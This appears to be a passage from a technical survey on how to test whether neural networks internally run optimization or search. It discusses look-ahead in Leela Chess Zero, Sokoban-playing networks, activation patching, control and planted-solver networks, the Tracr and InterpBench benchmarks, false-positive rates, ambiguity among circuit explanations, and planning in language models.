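The DRC can easily repeat a computation because it uses the same weights at every tick. Repetition is harder for Leela Chess Zero (Leela), whose network has 15 transformer layers with separate weights. Leela is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, and it normally combines the network with an external search program. Researchers study the network alone, which picks a move in one pass. The network has a vector for each of the 64 squares, so they can look for information about a future move in the vector for the square where the piece would land.

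Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead to this third move, the information it stores at h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move.

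The researchers tested this with activation patching, which replaces the activity at one place in a network with the activity from a slightly different input. The other input was the same position with a small change that affected Leela's choice much more than the weaker network's. Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the change, patching even the most influential one lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

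They also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Blocking this connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could read the third move from the network with 92% accuracy. Other heads follow the movement patterns of knights, bishops or rooks and occur throughout the network, so layers with separate weights have learned related operations.

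*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh was hard to decode. The mechanism varied with the type of position, and different heads mattered more depending on whether the moves led to checkmate. Patching the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect, even though a complete search would have to consider them. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the replies in these puzzles are obvious.

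Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which two lines of play were about equally good. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. A search that compares alternatives would be expected to respond this way.

### When the final layers override the solution

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied early readout to Leela and played chess using the moves decoded from each layer. The Elo rating of this play rose from 351 at the input to 993 at layer 5, then slowly to 1,117 at layer 11, before jumping to 2,268 at the output. The ranking of moves in the middle layers had almost no correlation with the final ranking. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a capture, then to a check, a quiet rook move and finally the correct knight sacrifice.

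Leela's ranking of moves therefore changes across layers, rather than starting out roughly right and getting sharper. Part of the change may come from the decoder, which fits the last layer best. But the moves decoded from intermediate layers follow recognizable chess principles, so the readout isn't just noise.

Sandmann and colleagues also found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The network still looked ahead in these "forgotten" puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern as before, and probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The final layers typically replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a safer one.

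To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, the researchers shifted the state at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so a general push toward attack could explain part of the gain. In a separate set of puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover solutions that earlier layers had found.

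Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. When the researchers applied it to the positions after the correct move and after the move Leela chose, it favored the correct move in 97% of forgotten puzzles. In these cases, a single pass does not select the move that the network would rate higher by evaluating the resulting positions. Finding look-ahead in a network is therefore not enough to predict its output.

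### Which tests carry over to discrete search

Running the network longer is a good test for the DRC, provided the researcher also checks what the extra steps change. More steps don't always help. In the 2024 study, the network solves one level with up to 16 thinking steps but not with 32. The test can't be used on Leela, which has no block to repeat. The 2024 study also examined a residual network that plays Sokoban with separate layers and no memory between moves. Probes could decode a plan from it, and the plan improved over the first few layers but not over additional game steps.

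Early readout also applies here, but the researcher has to decode a whole plan, which may change abruptly. A test that requires the answer to improve at every layer would reject searches that backtrack or that compare several candidates before choosing one.

Disturbing the state is still useful, but the DRC is expected to respond differently from ISTA. ISTA returns to the same solution after a disturbance. The DRC usually replaces a bad plan with a better one once the researchers stop interfering, but if two routes are equally good, a disturbance can permanently determine which one it chooses. A researcher should therefore look for both recovery from bad plans and switching between good ones.

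The cosine test doesn't work for discrete moves in a game, because no gradient leads from "push left" to "push up". The gradient of the training loss can't be used instead, because training alone can align the network's updates with it.

The symmetry of the Jacobian doesn't show whether the network compares alternatives either. If a plan grows only forward from the box, each square affects the next but not the previous one, so the Jacobian is asymmetric. If the plan grows equally in both directions, the effects can be symmetric.

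### Search or multi-step heuristics

The DRC extends paths in a straight line, turns at walls, erases dead ends and keeps the strongest direction. A skeptic could accurately describe all of this as heuristics, and each rule is local, like the rule in the parity calculation. But together the rules generate alternatives, test them against obstacles and eliminate some of them, while the parity calculation never has any alternatives to eliminate.

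The network's behavior on unfamiliar levels is also evidence against the idea that it relies on memorized patterns. Guez and colleagues found that its success rate fell by only 3.5% when they raised the number of boxes from four to seven. Bush and colleagues found that it revised its plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. "Search with a crude evaluation" therefore seems a fair description of the DRC, as long as the phrase isn't taken to mean that the network scores complete plans by their expected reward.

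The heuristic explanation is harder to rule out for Leela. A network trained on many games could learn that a knight sacrifice followed by a rook move works in a certain arrangement of pieces, and represent both moves without working out the consequences of either. Cruz says that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and the differences between types of position fit either explanation. The patching results show that Leela uses information about future moves, but not that it finds those moves by searching.

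## Combine the tests and rule out other explanations

Every test described so far can come out positive for a process that isn't an optimizer. A network that adds a stored answer a little at a time improves at every layer, the parity calculation recovers from any disturbance, and every contraction lowers some function. To make a convincing case, a researcher has to combine tests so that a process that wrongly passes one fails another, and has to know how often each test gives the wrong result.

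### An order of work

For an unknown network, the work could go through these stages:

| Stage | What the researcher does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Names the search space, iterate, update, objective and layers | Explanations fitted after the fact |
| Controls | Runs the planned tests on networks whose workings are known | Patterns that the architecture or ordinary training produces |
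| Cheap measurements | Records early readouts and update sizes, and adds extra steps if a block can repeat | Hypotheses that put the estimate in the wrong place |
| Interventions | Changes the estimate and compares the next update with the predicted one | Information that the network stores but doesn't use |
| Weight analysis | Checks whether the weights implement the update | Other computations that respond alike on the tested inputs |
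| New inputs | Writes down predictions, then runs the network | Objectives that fit only the tested inputs |

This order is a synthesis of the experiments covered so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says the field has no established standard, and proposes a protocol for interpretability research in general. Under that protocol, researchers also choose the behavior and the baselines before they begin the analysis. They repeat the analysis with different random seeds and settings, and report failures as well as successes.

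Controls come early because a test that flags an untrained network is hardly worth running on the trained one. The last two stages take a lot of work but catch errors that the others can't. Suppose a network runs ISTA with the dictionary columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the researcher has tested it only on multiples of the input (1, 0). A network with the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, −0.8) would produce the same estimate at every step and follow the same path back after any push. For the input (0, 1), however, the first network outputs (−0.5, 1) and the second outputs (0.5, −1). The researcher can tell them apart by trying that input or by reading the second row of Wₑ, which is (0.375, 0.5) in the first network and (0.375, −0.5) in the second.

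### Controls and planted solvers

An untrained copy has the same architecture as the network under study but random weights. If a test also gives a positive result for the copy, the architecture is enough to explain the result, as it was for the falling energy in Yang and colleagues' transformers. But the copy is a weak control because it can't do the task, so a test that distinguishes it from the trained network may only be detecting that training took place.

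The researcher therefore also needs a trained network that is known to do the task well by a direct mapping. A network trained on a task that seems to need no iteration is a weak choice, since nobody has checked how it works. It is safer to train a one-layer encoder, like Gregor and LeCun's baseline, and add fixed layers that reveal its answer gradually. This control is good at exposing tests that respond to any steady progress.

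Researchers can use planted solvers to measure the opposite error, failing to detect an optimizer that is there. The planted solvers should be hard to find for the same reasons a natural optimizer would be. Researchers can rotate the coordinates of the state, mix in unrelated features, or plant preconditioned steps and momentum instead of plain gradient descent. Each planted solver should still behave like a solver after training, which ordinary LISTA may not.

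### Networks with known algorithms

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, one layer marks every "x" with a 1 and a later attention layer averages the marks. Each variable has its own directions in the state, so a researcher can check whether a method finds the right variable in the right layer.

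Compiled networks are easier to read than real ones because most of their weights are zero and they store nothing in superposition. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the network's state into fewer dimensions. The network that measures the share of "x" tokens worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A sorting network stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the uncompressed network. The uncompressed network gave every possible target position its own dimension, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. Even this restricted training changed the planted computation, so the program no longer described it exactly.

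In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to implement known algorithms with more ordinary weights. They trained one for each of 85 compiled programs and one for a simplified circuit from the language model GPT-2. During training, they replaced the activity in one part of the transformer with that part's activity on another input, and required the output to change as the program's output did after the matching replacement. They also replaced activity in parts that should play no role, and penalized any change in the output. Without this penalty, those parts often did some of the computation.

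The resulting benchmark can separate methods that looked about equally good in an earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand. On 16 of the benchmark's models, one that deletes connections one by one while checking the output found the true circuits more reliably than one that learns which parts to keep. The planted circuits may not be perfect, since setting the supposedly idle parts to zero did affect the output, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

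Lindner and colleagues call evaluations on compiled models a "minimum bar", and so are evaluations on these trained models. The models are tiny and run one algorithm each, while a language model runs many at once. The examples in the two papers count, sort or match tokens, so they don't test whether a method recognizes an estimate moving toward the minimum of an objective. Tracr also can't directly express the gradient step of von Oswald and colleagues, because that step needs graded weights and Tracr's attention heads only select or ignore positions.

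A researcher could fill this gap by training a transformer with the InterpBench method, using ISTA as the program and its successive estimates as the variables. If the second estimate for the input (1, 0) replaced the second estimate in a run on (0, 1), the transformer would have to continue from (0.656, 0.219) toward (−0.5, 1), as ISTA would.

### What a positive result is worth

As a hypothetical example, suppose a test flags 18 of 20 planted solvers and 6 of 20 controls. Suppose the researcher also believes, before testing, that 10% of networks like the one under study contain an optimizer. Among 1,000 such networks, the expected results are:

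| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizers | 90 | 10 |
| Other networks | 270 | 630 |

The test flags 360 networks, of which 90 are optimizers, so a positive result raises the probability that a network is an optimizer from 10% to 25%. A positive result is still more likely to be a false alarm, even though the test catches 90% of planted solvers. A negative result lowers the probability to 1.6%, but only if natural optimizers are as easy to find as planted ones.

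With only 20 controls, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, which would put the 25% figure anywhere from about 46% down to 16%. The prior is also a guess. With a prior of 50%, the same positive result would give 75%.

The evidence from three such tests can be multiplied only if their errors are independent. One positive result triples the odds, so three independent ones would raise them from 1:9 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. But early readout, the loss per layer and the cosine test all use the same recorded states, and the network that adds its answer in installments passes all three. If the same 6 controls and the same 18 solvers pass every test, the second and third tests add no evidence, and the probability stays at the 25% reached after the first.

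The researcher can count how many planted solvers and controls pass the whole set of tests, rather than multiplying the results of individual tests. If 16 solvers and 2 controls pass, a network that passes has a 47% probability of containing a solver. A test that measures something new, such as the weights or the response to an unfamiliar input, will probably eliminate more controls than another measurement of the same states.

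### When several explanations fit

Even low error rates would not show which algorithm a network runs, because different explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Simpler logical operations can produce XOR in several ways, such as "either bit, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

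Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These subnetworks had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In these matches, changing the neurons had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable, so the interventions could not distinguish between the algorithms.

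The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem, and preferring the sparsest explanation didn't solve it either. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

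Toy networks may exaggerate the ambiguity, but it also appears in pretrained language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. Alternative circuits were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and obtained different circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher looking for an optimizer should therefore fix such choices in advance or report how the result changes with them.

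Interventions can also miss parts of a mechanism that has backups. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on Llama-2 7B in which several interchangeable pathways write the answer at the same time. Damaging one pathway changes little because another still works, but restoring one in a damaged run reveals it, since one is enough to produce the answer. If every component is necessary, damaging any one of them reveals it, and restoring a single one does little. Researchers should therefore use both tests.

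Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful if it supports prediction and control, even if others also fit. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations with different basic quantities and identical predictions. Some ambiguity about optimizers is similarly harmless. For example, doubling the Lasso objective and halving the step size leaves every update unchanged, so we don't need to determine which version is correct.

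The pragmatic reply is weaker when the explanations disagree about untried inputs, as the two mirrored dictionaries do. Predicting the network's behavior on such inputs is the main reason to look for an objective. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that when incompatible explanations fit all the evidence, choosing between them requires further assumptions. In the dictionary example, one new input is enough to decide between them, but a researcher who doesn't know the alternatives may not think to try it.

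### When the decoder does the work

To test a hypothesis about a network's internal variables, a researcher needs a decoder that maps the network's state to those variables. If the decoder is too flexible, it can carry out the hypothesized algorithm itself. Suppose a network carries the input (1, 0) unchanged through eight layers and computes the answer directly at the end. A flexible decoder at layer 5 could run five steps of ISTA on the stored input and return the fifth estimate. That estimate would match ISTA's exactly, even though the network performs none of ISTA's steps.

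*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that interventions don't solve this problem if the mapping is unrestricted. The proof covers interchange interventions, which replace a variable's value with its value from another input, in both the algorithm and the network. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some mapping makes the two match under these interventions, given a few assumptions. The main ones are that every layer's state preserves all information about the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that produces it. Roughly, the mapping can then recover the input from the network's state, compute what the algorithm would output, and choose a state that produces that output.

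The experiments went further than the theorem, because the match also appeared in networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other, whose name the model must supply. The hypothesized variable was the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, language models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100% of interventions. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping fit the model almost perfectly from the start of training. Running the same test on an untrained model would have shown that this positive result was uninformative.

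The usual restriction is to allow only linear mappings. In the same model, the linear mapping's success followed the model's performance much more closely and became nearly perfect only after full training. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction intuitively appealing but say they can't formally justify it. It may also exclude real variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear mapping, but cites one in small recurrent networks.

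Restricting the mapping to be linear is not a sufficient safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a hypothesized variable. In one case, the subject's gender appeared to control whether a verb was singular or plural. Gradient descent on a squared error without thresholding is especially easy to imitate because its estimate after any fixed number of steps is a linear function of the input. A linear decoder could therefore recover every estimate from a network that only passes the input along.

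An intervention can distinguish this imitation from a real solver. Changing the state until the decoder gives a different estimate also changes the stored input, so later decoded estimates move toward the solution to the changed problem. A real solver with separate access to the original input would return to the original solution.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) discusses a stricter requirement, in which every variable has its own part of the state and no two parts overlap. It notes that without this requirement, even a perfect match under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. For an optimizer, meeting the requirement would mean locating the estimate separately from the problem. But the requirement depends on choosing the right variables. The transformers of von Oswald and colleagues store the residuals in their tokens but not the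 regression weights w, so they would fail if w were the chosen variable.

Testing the mapping on new inputs seems the most useful restriction, because it doesn't assume how the network encodes its variables. When Sutter and colleagues fitted flexible mappings on one set of names and tested them on another, the mappings no longer worked well. The mappings did work on new examples with familiar names, so a random split into training and test data is not enough. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that a memorized mapping can't handle.

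### What a negative result can miss

A negative result applies only to the hypothesis and the parts of the network that the researcher tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, although one could be in the other 70%. A report should therefore say, for example, that a linear search of layers 10 to 20 found no estimate that improves, not that the network contains no optimizer.

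An optimizer that takes only one or two steps is easy to overlook. Two updates give a single ratio, which can't show whether the process converges at a steady rate, and one step from zero may look the same as a direct mapping. An optimizer can also work in coordinates that the researcher didn't consider, in which case a search for the estimate would find nothing.

Tests on random inputs can miss search that a network rarely uses. If a network searches on one input in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random inputs has less than a 10% chance of including one that triggers search. About 30,000 inputs would give a 95% chance, but averaging the results would still hide it. The researcher would have to examine unusual inputs individually, or choose inputs likely to need search, such as problems on which familiar shortcuts give the wrong answer.

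### Optimization spread over generated text

A language model can also optimize by repeatedly drafting an answer, finding a fault, and writing a better draft. The iterate is then at least partly in the text, and one step can take hundreds of forward passes, so a test of a single pass could miss the optimization.

How much the written text contributes to the computation depends on how much the model has computed before writing it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) trained probes on models' internal states to predict their later reasoning. The results suggest that a model is unlikely to have computed its full line of reasoning before it starts writing, although early states may contain a rough version of it for simple tasks. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), models generated sequences of random samples. Their states predicted the next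 few tokens much better than tokens further ahead. As the models' own output accumulated, the states explained nearly 80% of the variance in future tokens for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. This is consistent with the models using their own text to form a plan, but a longer context can also make the next tokens easier to predict.

Probes show only that information is present. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) therefore counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word. It calls this forward planning. In backward planning, the future word also shapes the text leading up to it. Both improve with model size, but forward planning develops faster. When completing rhyming couplets, even the large models in the study tracked the rhyme without planning backward from it. Earlier work, by contrast, found evidence of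 longer-range planning in Claude Haiku, including evidence cited by *Where's the Plan?* (2026) that the plan moves to the line break. Neither kind of planning shows that a model compares alternatives using an objective.

Text has the advantage that a researcher can read and edit it. If a model writes successive estimates for the two-column problem, the researcher can replace one with (0.9, 0.2) and run the model again from there. The rerun is necessary because the model would otherwise use the keys and values it stored for the original text. A model following ISTA should write (0.825, 0.05) next. If the model instead writes the same estimate as before the edit, its answer probably doesn't depend on the written estimates.

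### How far the methods reach in large models

Measurements that need little compute already work on large open models. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers and measured updates in a model with 70 billion parameters. Weight analysis and the search for complete circuits lag well behind. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a single behavior. The unexplained part could contain an optimizer. Explanations of small networks can also be incomplete. Since 2023, researchers have twice revised their account of how networks learn group operations, a type of abstract arithmetic.

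One common approach replaces parts of the model with simpler components that are easier to interpret, and looks for circuits in the replacement. Training these components for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and the survey describes the method as intractable for frontier models. The replacement may also compute the same outputs by a different algorithm, so the presence or absence of an optimizer in it doesn't show whether the original has one.

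Many current language models also use mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many small networks called experts. If a researcher disturbs an estimate in such a model, later layers may select different experts. The response then reflects both the changed estimate and the different weights, which makes it harder to compare with the update that the hypothesis predicts.
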